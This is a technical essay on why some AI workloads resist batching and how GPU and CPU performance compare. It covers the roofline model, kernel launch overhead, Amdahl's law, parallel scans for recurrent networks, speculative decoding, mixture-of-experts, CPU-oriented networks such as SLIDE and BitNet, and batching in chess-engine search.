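The roofline formula assumes that the chip always has enough independent work in progress to keep either its arithmetic units or its memory busy. In *Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Applications using the Roofline Model*, Yang and Williams (2019) advise GPU programmers to check this first, before examining how well a program uses the chip's arithmetic and bandwidth. A program can fail this check for several reasons, which people often treat as one problem.

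| Obstacle | Example | Would more simultaneous requests help? |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | A language model must choose one token before it computes the next | Yes, because the chip can advance many texts by one token together |
| The input determines which instructions run | A theorem prover applies different rules to different formulas | Only if enough requests follow the same path |
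| The data are scattered through memory | A recommendation system looks up a few rows of a huge table | Not much, because each request reads different rows |
| Each step is too small to cover the cost of launching it | A network with narrow layers finishes each layer in less time than it takes to start the next | Yes, because a larger batch gives each step more work |
| Too few requests arrive together | One person uses an assistant on a phone | Yes, but there are none to add |

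Dependent steps are especially easy to confuse with a shortage of requests. A language model writing for one person on a phone runs with a batch size of one, but a datacenter with thousands of users can fill large batches with the same model. Whether a system is hard to batch can therefore depend as much on where it runs as on how it works.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how much batching a few requests helps. On an H100, a model with about 7 billion weights took 11.8 milliseconds to produce one token for one text, and 14.8 milliseconds to produce one for each of four texts. Throughput rose 3.2-fold, while each user waited 25% longer for each token. The benefit shrinks as texts get longer, because each text needs its own stored data. With 16,384 tokens of context per text, four texts took 55 milliseconds per step and used 79 gigabytes of memory.

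Adding requests helps less when the data is scattered. Memory delivers data in blocks, so a program that uses 4 bytes from each 32-byte block wastes seven-eighths of the bandwidth. Even programs that read memory in order can fall well short of the achievable bandwidth. On the Opteron X2, Williams and colleagues measured 15 gigabytes per second from a fully optimised program, but only 2.7 from one that read memory in order without their other optimisations. CPUs handle scattered data better when it fits in their large caches, but otherwise they have to wait for memory too.

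### The cost of launching a step

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of small programs called kernels, which each perform one or a few operations. The CPU normally launches each kernel. In *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*, Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues (2025) measured that launching a kernel that does nothing takes 2.3 to 2.8 microseconds, depending on the machine. The software that decides which kernel to launch adds more time, which helps explain the 10 to 100 microseconds mentioned earlier for Python programs.

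At batch size 1, a GPU can take longer to launch a small layer than to run it. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) measured a launch overhead of 2.1 microseconds on an H100. The GPU could read 7 megabytes from memory in that time, enough for all the weights of a layer with about 1,900 inputs and outputs, so any smaller layer takes less time to run than to launch. On a B200 with the same launch overhead, the threshold would be about 2,900 inputs and outputs, so faster memory puts more layers below it.

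Large batches hide this delay because the CPU can queue up the next kernels while the GPU is still working. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested two small language models that read text but don't write it. The delay began to be hidden at a batch size of about 8 on machines with an A100 or H100, and about 32 on the GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with NVIDIA's Grace CPU. They attribute the difference mainly to the GH200's faster GPU memory, which lets the GPU finish each kernel sooner and wait for the CPU again. They also found that the Grace CPU's slower cores lengthened the delay at small batch sizes. The speed of a GPU running small batches can therefore depend on the CPU's single-thread speed, which has been growing slowly.

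Chen's measurements show that this limits the gains from better GPUs. When generating one text at a time, NVIDIA's L4, a cheap datacenter GPU with a memory bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes per second, reached about 80% of the speed its memory would allow. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but was only about four times as fast, reaching 27% of its limit.

To measure how much of the shortfall came from launches, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of launches once and then replays it. The time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100, but by only about 3% on the L4. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead, but the figures only partly support this. Reading the weights should take about 4.6 milliseconds, so replaying the launches removed only 3 of the roughly 10 extra milliseconds.

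Spector and colleagues identified other delays. A kernel normally can't start until the slowest part of the previous one has finished, and then it has to wait for its first data to arrive. They avoided many of these waits by combining all of the kernels in a language model with 1.2 billion weights, about a hundred, into one. On an H100, the combined kernel used 78% of the memory bandwidth, while two popular serving programs used at most 50%.

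But on a B200, the combined kernel reached only about half the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. Of the roughly 600 microseconds it took per token, it spent 30 waiting for weights and 250 passing intermediate results from one step to the next. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth but ran this model only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Larger models should come closer to the bandwidth limit because they spend a larger share of their time reading weights. For small models at batch size 1, even the 29.6% annual growth in bandwidth overstates the gain in speed.

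Better software can recover some of this loss. Cohere (2026) calculated that bandwidth limits one model to 470 tokens per second on an H100, but the serving program vLLM reached 185. To close the gap, Cohere built a full serving system around a combined kernel. *MPK* (2026) describes a compiler that combines kernels automatically and reduces latency by a factor of up to 1.7.

These methods work best when the program does the same thing every time. In a test by Vellaisamy and colleagues, the most thorough compilation of a small model took 387 seconds and sped up the arrival of its first token by a factor of 1.3. Changing the batch size would have required compiling the model again. These methods are harder to use on a program whose path depends on its input, so one obstacle to batching can make another harder to remove.

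### GPU and CPU speeds in practice

Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019) made an early systematic comparison of hardware for training, where large batches are common. In *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, they generated networks of many shapes and trained them on a V100 GPU, a 16-core Intel CPU and a board with four TPU v2 chips. The TPU did best with large batches, which fill its grid of multipliers. The GPU did better with small ones because it could divide them among its cores more flexibly. Larger batches raised the throughput of both accelerators considerably but hardly changed the CPU's, since a small batch already kept the CPU busy.

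The type of layer also mattered. Convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image, all trained faster on the TPU than on the GPU. Fully connected networks use each weight only once per input. The TPU was faster for 62% of them, but the GPU was better for the larger ones, and only the CPU, with 120 gigabytes of memory, could hold the largest.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, reached up to 46% of the CPU's peak speed, but less than 26% of the TPU's and less than 9% of the GPU's. An accelerator can still be faster than a CPU when most of its capacity is unused, because its peak is so much higher. 9% of the V100 GPU's peak is 11 trillion FLOP/s, while 46% of the CPU's is 0.9 trillion.

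Some of the waste was due to immature software. Updates to Google's software made some recurrent networks nearly ten times as fast on the same TPU within seven months. The study's hardware is now obsolete. Its recurrent networks also used batches of at least 16, so it provides little evidence about single inputs, which more recent work covers.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) timed three small language models that read a text once and return a probability. With 8-bit weights and one request at a time, an NVIDIA A800 GPU took a median of 18, 24 and 47 milliseconds. Sixteen threads of an Intel server CPU took 430, 820 and 2,000 milliseconds, 24 to 42 times as long.

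Even a single request can contain many inputs. A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so with a 500-token prompt it uses each weight 500 times per fetch, much like a batch of 500. It works on one token at a time only when it writes its answer, so a fair test of batch size 1 has to time the two phases separately.

*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) timed prompt reading and writing separately on a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA T4, an older GPU. With models of 7 billion weights, the CPU took roughly 17 to 22 milliseconds to read each token of the prompt, while the GPU's time was too small to make out on the same chart. When writing, the GPU typically took a few milliseconds per token and the CPU often took tens. The GPU was faster in both phases, but by a much smaller factor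 when writing.

On phones, the CPU and GPU share memory, so the roofline model predicts little difference between them at batch size 1. *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, roughly matched this prediction. Answers took 14 to 24 seconds on a phone's GPU and 28 to 85 seconds on its CPU, but almost all of the difference came from reading the prompt. On the CPU, the time to the first token rose from 13 to 55 seconds as the prompt grew longer.

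The CPU can even be faster than the GPU. In *Challenging GPU Dominance*, Zhang and Huang (2025) used a seven-token prompt on an iPhone 15 Pro, which left almost nothing to process in parallel. A model with a billion 16-bit weights generated 17 tokens per second on the CPU and 12.8 on the GPU, but the GPU was generally faster for models with more than 1.5 billion weights. Zhang and Huang suspect that launch and memory-transfer overheads slowed the GPU, but Apple's tools did not let them confirm it.

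*Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) divided each chip's speed by its peak memory bandwidth. For models with 4-bit weights, this adjustment brought an ordinary PC processor closer to the GPU. But bandwidth did not explain all the differences in speed, because a specialised chip with about the same bandwidth as the GPU was over 50% faster.

Memory size can also rule out a GPU, however fast it is. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on two PCs whose GPUs had too little memory to hold it. The CPUs ran it at 2.36 and 0.62 tokens per second, which is too slow for conversation but usable for summarising medical records overnight.

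Across these tests, the GPU's advantage is largest when there is parallel work to do. For single tokens, the advantage depends mostly on how much faster the GPU's memory is than the CPU's, so it is large in a datacenter and small on a phone.

### Amdahl's law

Many AI systems mix work that suits an accelerator with work that doesn't. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only one part. If that part takes a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

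1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a program spends 90% of its time in a neural network and 10% in sequential code. Making the network 10 times faster speeds up the program 5.3 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up 9.2 times. No accelerator can take it past 10.

Amdahl's law applies inside neural networks too. Adding two lists of 4-byte numbers takes one operation for every 8 bytes read, an intensity of 0.125 operations per byte, and a larger batch doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues found that a translation network spent about 20% of its time on memory-limited operations, even with a batch of 4,096 and matrix multiplications large enough to use the TPU fully. They also used Amdahl's law to estimate how much of the work did not spread across the board's eight TPU cores. For fully connected networks, that share was up to 60%, but at the largest batch size it was at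 most 16% for nine in ten of them.

The growth argument depends on how the mixture changes over time. The following table starts from the same program and assumes that its neural network speeds up by 68.7% a year, the rate for large batches on the top GPUs. It also assumes that the sequential code speeds up by 10% a year, which is generous for a single CPU thread.

| Years from now | Speed of the whole program | Annual growth over the previous five years | Share of time in sequential code |
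|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | – | 10% |
| 5 | 7.8× | 51% | 49% |
| 10 | 23× | 24% | 89% |
| 15 | 41× | 12% | 99% |

Consider a program that initially spends a tenth of its time on the CPU and the rest on the GPU. At first it improves almost as fast as the GPU, but eventually it improves at nearly the rate of the CPU. A GPU-based system can therefore lose most of its growth advantage even if only a small part of its work is sequential.

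This assumes that the program keeps doing the same work. Developers can instead use a faster GPU to run a larger network in the same time, which keeps most of the running time on the GPU. Whether that helps depends on how much a larger network improves the results.

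## Neural networks that resist batching, and networks built for CPUs

Several kinds of neural network that once looked unsuited to GPUs now run on them in large batches, though this usually required extra arithmetic or a restriction on the network's design. Other researchers have instead designed networks to run well on CPUs.

### Tree-structured networks

Some language networks follow the grammar of a sentence. The program turns each word into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors in pairs, moving up the parse tree until one vector represents the whole sentence. Trees differ in shape, so the input determines which operations run and in what order. In 2016, Bowman and colleagues called efficient batching of these networks "impossible in standard implementations". Neubig, Goldberg and Dyer wrote in *On-the-fly Operation Batching in Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017) that all work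 published before that year seems to have trained these networks on one sentence at a time.

Looks, Herreshoff and colleagues (2017) solved the problem in *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs* with dynamic batching, which they released in the TensorFlow Fold library. Before computing anything, the program works out how many levels of earlier results each operation depends on. It then runs all operations of the same type and level together, whichever tree they come from. For example, a four-word sentence might group as ((a b) (c d)) and a three-word sentence as ((e f) g). Combining a with b, c with d, and e with f makes one batch of three. The last combination in each sentence makes a batch of two, so the five operations take two steps.

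On a consumer GPU, the time per tree fell from 161 milliseconds without batching to 1.3 milliseconds in batches of 256, a 120-fold speedup. On a workstation with two 8-core CPUs, it fell from 517 to 18 milliseconds, a 28-fold speedup. Batching therefore raised the GPU's lead from about 3-fold to more than 13-fold. Moving data into and out of the batches takes time, and in the largest GPU batches Fold took about 60% longer than hand-written batching of identically shaped trees.

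Grouping by level misses some chances to batch, because the same operation can occur at different levels in sentences of different lengths. Neubig and colleagues' toolkit, DyNet, instead keeps a list of operations whose inputs are ready and runs all those of one type together. It starts with the types that tend to come early, so that operations of later types can accumulate. The table shows training speed in sentences per second, with batches of 64 sentences.

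| Task | CPU, unbatched | CPU, batched | GPU, unbatched | GPU, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling words with a recurrent network | 16.8 | 156 | 56.2 | 367 |
| Tree-structured network | 50.2 | 357 | 76.5 | 661 |
| Parsing a sentence one decision at a time | 16.8 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 90.1 |

The parser gained least. Each of its decisions determines which vectors the next one uses, so Neubig and colleagues could batch the work only by running 64 parsers side by side and advancing them all one decision at a time. Even then, the GPU was 1.5 times as fast as the CPU.

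Fold also requires the whole tree in advance, but in some networks the tree's shape is determined only as it is built. *Improving the Expressiveness of Deep Learning Frameworks with Recursion* (2018) describes a system that handles these networks by running branches in parallel as they appear. This provides parallel work only when several branches are ready at once.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and maintains a vector called its state. It updates the state by

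h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the new element. The whole text is available during training, but the program still needs the 999th state to compute the 1,000th. It can process many texts side by side. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can also process all the positions in each text at once.

If the update is linear, meaning that h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t, the program can take a shortcut. Two linear updates in a row amount to a single linear update, so the program can combine neighbouring updates before it knows the state they apply to. Suppose four updates turn h into 2h + 1, 3h + 2, h + 4 and 2h. The first two combine into 6h + 5 while, at the same time, the last two combine into 2h + 8. Those results combine into 12h + 18. Starting from h = 1, this gives 30, the same answer as working through the states 3, 11, 15 and 30 in order.

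This method is called a parallel scan, and a fuller version also computes the intermediate states. A sequence of 8,192 elements takes 13 rounds of combining instead of 8,192 steps. The scan does more arithmetic in total, but a GPU has spare arithmetic capacity.

Mamba, the best-known recent linear recurrent network, can use a parallel scan in training. An alternative is to split the sequence into chunks and use matrix multiplication within each chunk, which makes use of tensor cores (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *M²RNN*).

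Combining updates in this way restricts what the network can compute. It takes little computation only if a_t is simple, so Mamba makes a_t a diagonal matrix, which means that each component of the state changes independently of the others. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested single-layer networks on parity, which means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Mamba2 scored 51% and a transformer 53%, hardly better than guessing, while two nonlinear recurrent networks scored 100%. The result exaggerates the need for nonlinearity, because a linear network could solve parity by flipping the sign of its state at every 1. Mamba can't do this because its multipliers are always positive. But according to Mishra and colleagues, diagonal linear updates also rule out harder tasks, such as tracking five objects as they change places.

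A parallel scan does not work directly on nonlinear updates, because applying one nonlinear function after another generally produces a more complicated function (*A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems*, 2025).

Danieli and colleagues got around this with Newton's method. The program guesses every state in the sequence, replaces the update near each guess with a linear approximation, and solves the linear version with a parallel scan. This gives better guesses, and the program repeats the process until they converge. In the worst case it needs as many rounds as there are elements in the sequence, but three were enough for the networks they tested.

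Their code ran up to 665 times as fast as simple step-by-step code. It let them train nonlinear recurrent networks with about 7 billion weights, which reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The nonlinear networks beat a transformer of similar size, which reached 9.55, but not Mamba2, the best linear network, which reached 8.62.

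Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the networks, because combining two linear approximations means multiplying two matrices whose width is the size of the state. For a state with 4,096 components, that takes 69 billion multiplications per pair. They made the networks' recurrence matrices diagonal, as in Mamba. This cuts the number to a few thousand, but other layers then have to mix the components.

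Mishra and colleagues object that this removes much of what made nonlinear networks attractive. They add that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new network will need, and that running the steps in order may be faster. Their network keeps the sequential steps but makes each one larger. Its state is a matrix, so every step is a matrix multiplication big enough for tensor cores even when the batch is small. This takes more arithmetic per step, and training is still slow, so they use such layers sparingly. Replacing one layer of an existing model brought most of the accuracy gain with little loss of training speed.

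Work on both approaches continues. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) combines Newton's method with chunks. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) replaces the chain of updates with a balanced tree, so the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

### Language models writing one token at a time

A busy server batches many users' texts and adds one token to each per step, but the answers end at different times. Suppose the server has room for four texts and receives eight requests, whose answers will be 2, 3, 5, 10, 8, 7, 3 and 2 tokens long. If it finishes the first four before starting the rest, each group takes as many steps as its longest answer has tokens, which is 10 for the first and 8 for the second. The server produces 40 tokens in 18 steps, and 44% of its places are empty on average.

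Continuous batching fills each place as soon as it becomes free. The fifth request starts after step 2, the sixth after step 3, the seventh after step 5 and the eighth after step 8. All eight answers are complete after 10 steps, with no empty places, so throughput is 1.8 times as high. Real servers do less well because requests arrive irregularly and reading new prompts also takes time.

Continuous batching doesn't help a person using a model alone. Speculative decoding can help by creating parallel work within a single text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check takes hardly longer than producing one token, since most of the time goes into reading the large model's weights. The program keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first rejected one, which it replaces with a token from the large model. If the large model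 accepts the whole draft, the same pass also supplies one extra token. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as text generated by the large model alone.

Say that the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1 millisecond per token. A round with four drafted tokens then takes 14 milliseconds. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability p, the expected number of tokens per round is

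1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴.

| Chance of accepting each token | Tokens per round | Milliseconds per token | Speed relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.36 | 4.2 | 2.4× |
| 50% | 1.94 | 7.2 | 1.4× |
| 20% | 1.25 | 11.2 | 0.9× |

The gain from speculative decoding depends on how predictable the text is and on whether the chip has idle arithmetic units. A B200 needs a batch of roughly 300 to reach its peak speed, so a server generating 300 texts at once has no spare capacity for checking drafts, and every rejected token displaces useful work.

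### Mixture-of-experts models and sparse weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. In each of its mixture-of-experts layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts.

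This saves a lot of arithmetic but shrinks the batches, because each expert receives on average 8/256, or 1/32, of the tokens. To give every expert a batch of 281 tokens, the B200's machine balance, the server has to process about 9,000 tokens at once.

Medium-sized batches are particularly awkward. If the router chose at random, 32 tokens would use about 163 of the 256 experts. The chip would read the weights of all 163, but each expert would process only 1.6 tokens on average. In an ordinary layer, all 32 tokens would use every weight.

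The usual remedy is to pool tokens from many users and spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip reads few weights and uses them for many tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 320-GPU unit for generating text, in which each GPU holds one expert per layer. Each expert still usually gets no more than 256 tokens at a time, and memory access remains the bottleneck. The chips also have to exchange data at every layer that contains experts, and a chip holding a popular expert can delay the others.

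Setting individual weights to zero also saves arithmetic, but tensor cores can skip zeros only when they follow a regular pattern. Irregularly scattered zeros, known as unstructured sparsity, would help only if they filled whole blocks. If 90% of the weights are zero, at random positions, fewer than one 4×4 block in five is all zeros, and a 16×16 block practically never is.

A GPU's ordinary cores can skip scattered zeros, but they are much slower. The speeds that Dongarra and colleagues list show how the break-even point has moved:

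| | V100 | A100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of tensor cores relative to ordinary cores | 4× | 4× | 7.4× | 28× |
| Share of zeros at which ordinary cores break even | 75% | 75% | 86% | 96% |

These are best cases for sparsity, since they ignore the time needed to find the remaining weights. A network with 90% zeros could have run faster than a dense one on the V100 but would be almost three times slower on the B200. Sparsity can still help at small batch sizes, where reading weights takes most of the time, although the program must also store the position of each remaining weight.

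### Learning from one example at a time

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Early algorithms updated the agent after every action and then discarded the experience. Later algorithms, which train deep neural networks, usually store past experiences and learn from batches of them, or collect experience from many simulated copies of the environment on a GPU. A physical robot produces only one experience at a time, and its onboard computer may have too little memory to store many of them.

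In streaming reinforcement learning, an agent learns from each experience once, as it arrives. This used to fail with deep networks, partly because successive experiences are so similar that the updates become unstable. The methods in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) overcome this by rescaling the inputs and rewards and limiting the size of each update. They also keep a fading record of how each weight contributed to recent predictions, so a later reward can adjust those weights without stored experiences. One of these agents learned the video game Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller, the kind of tiny processor found in household appliances.

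The drawback is that the agent needs more experience. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient". They reduce the problem by also training the agent to predict its own future internal representations, so it learns more from each frame, and their method still runs on a few CPU cores. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sizes each update by how much it should change the network's output.

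*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that learning from scratch in a stream is inefficient for harder tasks, such as four-legged walking. It therefore trains the robot's network in batches in simulation and uses streaming only to adapt it afterwards, so most of the learning still happens on hardware that suits large batches.

### SLIDE: computing only the neurons that matter

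In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) present a training program of the same name designed for CPUs. (The chess network NNUE, covered in the next section, is a more widely used network built for CPUs.) They tested SLIDE on tasks with a very large number of possible answers. On one dataset, Amazon-670K, the network has to recommend products from a list of 670,091. It has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output neuron per product, so over 99% of the computation is in the output layer. Nearly all of those output neurons are irrelevant to any given customer.

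SLIDE finds the relevant output neurons by locality-sensitive hashing, which is more likely to give two vectors the same short code if they are similar. One version draws random planes through the space of vectors and records which side of each plane a vector falls on. Nine planes give a nine-bit code, and the program sorts the output neurons into buckets by the codes of their weights. It repeats this with different planes to make 50 tables. For each new input, it computes the codes of the hidden layer's output and looks in the matching buckets.

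Suppose two vectors fall on the same side of a random plane with probability p. They then share a bucket in at least one of the 50 tables with probability

1 − (1 − p⁹)⁵⁰.

This is 9% for perpendicular vectors (p = 0.5), 87% for p = 0.7 and almost 100% for p = 0.9. SLIDE usually stops before searching every table. On Amazon-670K, it computed about 3,000 output neurons per input, which cut the arithmetic in that layer by a factor of more than 200.

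Each input uses a different small set of neurons, so the memory accesses are scattered and there are no large blocks to multiply. SLIDE gives each input in a batch to its own CPU thread. The threads update the weights without waiting for one another, because two inputs rarely change the same weights.

On 44 CPU cores, SLIDE trained the Amazon-670K network in 1 hour, while Google's TensorFlow software took 3.5 hours on a V100 GPU. In *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021) then made SLIDE two to seven times faster on the same hardware by rearranging its data in memory and using wider SIMD instructions and 16-bit numbers. On four 28-core CPUs, their best version was 7.8 times as fast as the V100 on Amazon-670K.

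The comparison's main weakness is that it changes the algorithm and the chip together. SLIDE did less than a hundredth of the arithmetic in the main layer but was only 3.5 times as fast. *G-SLIDE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues) ran the same kind of hashing on a consumer GPU, the RTX 2080 Ti. It needed custom GPU routines because existing libraries did not support a different set of active neurons for every input. The GPU version completed each pass through the training data 11.9 times as fast as SLIDE on a 32-core CPU on Amazon-670K, and 20.8 times as fast on another dataset. Even a sevenfold improvement to the CPU program would not have closed either gap.

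The network was also an unusually poor fit for a GPU. Its output layer has only 128 inputs, so unless the outputs stay in cache, the layer's arithmetic intensity in 16-bit arithmetic is at most 128 operations per byte, however large the batch. This is below the V100's machine balance of 139. At the batch size of 256 that Chen and colleagues used on Amazon-670K, the intensity is about 85. Few networks have so much of their computation in one very wide layer.

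G-Research, a financial research firm, tried to reproduce the result by rewriting the program in another language, with mixed success (*Implementing SLIDE*, 2022). Its version beat a V100 GPU on one of the original datasets, but a single answer was correct for almost 40% of that dataset's test cases, so even a crude model could do well. On Amazon-670K, its version failed to match SLIDE's published accuracy, and an ordinary network on the GPU learned fastest. The rewritten program may be at fault, but G-Research suspected that hashing makes training difficult to get right.

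Comparisons with GPUs can also be unfair to CPUs. Researchers had been reporting GPUs as ten times faster even when the two had similar peak speeds, but Hadjis, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Omnivore*, found that popular CPU software for image networks left out standard batching techniques. Adding them made training on CPUs at least 5.5 times faster. Caffe, a widely used program, had reached only 18% of a CPU's peak speed, while their own software reached 56%.

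### Low-bit models and experts on the CPU

More recent networks for CPUs are designed mainly to generate text for one user, where weights with fewer bits save time because the chip can read them faster. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second needs 140 milliseconds to read 7 billion 16-bit weights, but only 17.5 milliseconds if each weight has two bits.

Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion weights that are all −1, 0 or +1. (The 1.58 in the name is the number of bits needed to distinguish three values.) Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it, so the CPU hardly needs fast multipliers. On a laptop CPU, the model produced a token every 29 milliseconds, compared with 65 milliseconds for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 16-bit model with a slightly higher average test score.

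BitNet's weights took up 0.4 gigabytes, 6.5 times less than Qwen's 2.6, but BitNet ran only 2.2 times as fast. This is partly because the CPU also has to read the vocabulary table for every token, and these sizes leave it out. Developers must also train the model with three-valued weights from the start, because rounding an ordinary model's weights this coarsely would ruin it.

Small weights help GPUs too, but a faster chip would make little difference to someone reading the answer as it appears. 29 milliseconds per token is about 34 tokens per second, which is already faster than most people read.

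A server can split a mixture-of-experts model between its CPU and GPU. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 fills about 336 gigabytes, more than any single GPU of its time could hold. The server can keep the experts in ordinary memory, where the CPU runs them, and put the rest of the model on one GPU. Each token needs about 20 billion weights from the chosen experts, or 10 gigabytes. A 2025 AMD server CPU with a memory bandwidth of 576 gigabytes per second can read them in 18 milliseconds. Sending them to the GPU over a standard 64-gigabyte-per-second connection would take 160 milliseconds, so it is better to run the experts on the CPU, even though it does arithmetic more slowly.

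*KTransformers* (2025) describes a system built on this idea for servers with few simultaneous users. It processes prompts with the matrix units in Intel's CPUs, and runs the CPU and GPU at the same time. It processed prompts 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast as earlier systems that split a model between the two chips, and generated text 1.25 to 4.1 times as fast. Delaying the output of some experts until a later layer let the chips overlap more of their work, which raised throughput by up to another 45% and lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.5%. With many users, each expert would receive larger batches and the CPU's arithmetic speed would become the bottleneck, so large services have good reason to keep their experts on accelerators.

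### Networks that cannot be batched

Tree-structured networks went from "impossible" to a 120-fold speedup in about a year because the software improved, with no change to the networks themselves. Recurrent networks are harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when Newton's method can speed up such a sequence and when it can't.

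The answer depends on what happens to small errors. If two copies of a network start in slightly different states, the difference between them after t steps is roughly proportional to e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Over 100 steps, the difference shrinks about 22,000-fold if λ is −0.1, but if λ is +0.1, the system is chaotic and the difference grows by the same factor.

Newton's method works well when λ is negative. Given enough parallel hardware, its running time for T steps then grows at most in proportion to (log T)², and (log₂ T)² is only about 400 for a million steps. When λ is positive, a set of guesses can satisfy every equation in the sequence almost exactly and still be far from the true states. The errors then give little indication of how to improve the guesses, and the method takes so many rounds that running the steps in order is faster. This applies to any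 method that searches for the whole sequence by reducing the errors in its equations, but Gonzalez and colleagues did not rule out other parallel methods.

Speculative decoding also guesses later results before the earlier ones are final, and it similarly saves time only if enough guesses are right. The same approach may work for many other sequential computations. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) lists the sampling steps of image generators and even the successive layers of a deep network as candidates.

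A computation may therefore look sequential only because nobody has yet found a good way to predict its intermediate results. It is hard to parallelize when each step depends on an earlier result that can't be predicted with less compute.

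## Neural networks inside a search: chess engines and theorem provers

Chess engines and theorem provers search by examining one possibility and using the result to choose the next. A program that must wait for each evaluation before choosing the next has nothing to batch, so search should be among the worst tasks for an accelerator. Search also allows a direct test of the growth argument, because strong CPU-based and GPU-based systems compete on the same problems.

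### Alpha-beta search

A chess engine looks ahead by building a tree of positions, in which each branch is a legal move. At some depth it stops and applies an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming each player picks the best available move.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as searching the whole tree, but skips most of it. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it half a pawn ahead. It then considers move B, and the first reply it checks would leave it a pawn behind. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worse than A, and the engine skips the other replies to B.

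With 35 legal moves per position, a tree six moves deep (three for each player) ends in 1.8 billion positions. If the engine always tries the best move first, alpha-beta search needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of them.

These skips also make alpha-beta search hard to batch. A program could send all 35 replies to B to a GPU at once, but if the first one refutes B, the other 34 evaluations are wasted. This happens often, because good engines try the most likely refutation first. Stockfish skips even more work by dropping some moves without examining them fully and searching others less deeply (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*).

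An engine can run a search on each of many cores, all sharing a table of results. A 256-core machine then needs up to 256 evaluations at about the same time. But each core would have to wait for the GPU's result before continuing, and the cores already duplicate some of one another's work.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one position at a time and puts more effort into promising moves. In the version that most neural-network engines use, the network takes a position and returns an estimate of the game's result, from −1 to +1, along with a probability for each legal move. Each round starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

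Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found so far after the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of earlier visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high P but that the search has rarely tried. When the round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q and n for every move along the path.

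This is sequential too, because each evaluation changes the numbers that guide the next round. But a single result usually changes them only slightly, so the program can start more rounds before the first result arrives. However, every round would then follow the same path to the same position. One common remedy, called a virtual loss, is to temporarily count each pending evaluation as a defeat.

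Suppose that N is 100 and c is 1.5. Move A has 60 visits, an average result of 0.20 and a probability of 0.5. Move B has 39 visits, an average result of 0.15 and a probability of 0.3. The table shows how virtual losses lower A's value, with N kept fixed for simplicity.

| Evaluations pending below A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.263 |
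| 3 | 0.260 | 0.263 |

The program sends three rounds below A and the fourth below B. The same rule spreads the three rounds over different positions further down, so the program can collect a batch of four without waiting for any result.

Batching makes the search slightly worse, because the program chooses the later positions in a batch before it has the results of the earlier ones. If the first result shows that A loses, the other evaluations below A are mostly wasted. This matters more in short searches. With batches of 256, the program gets new results only about three times in a search of 800 positions, but nearly 4,000 times in a search of a million.

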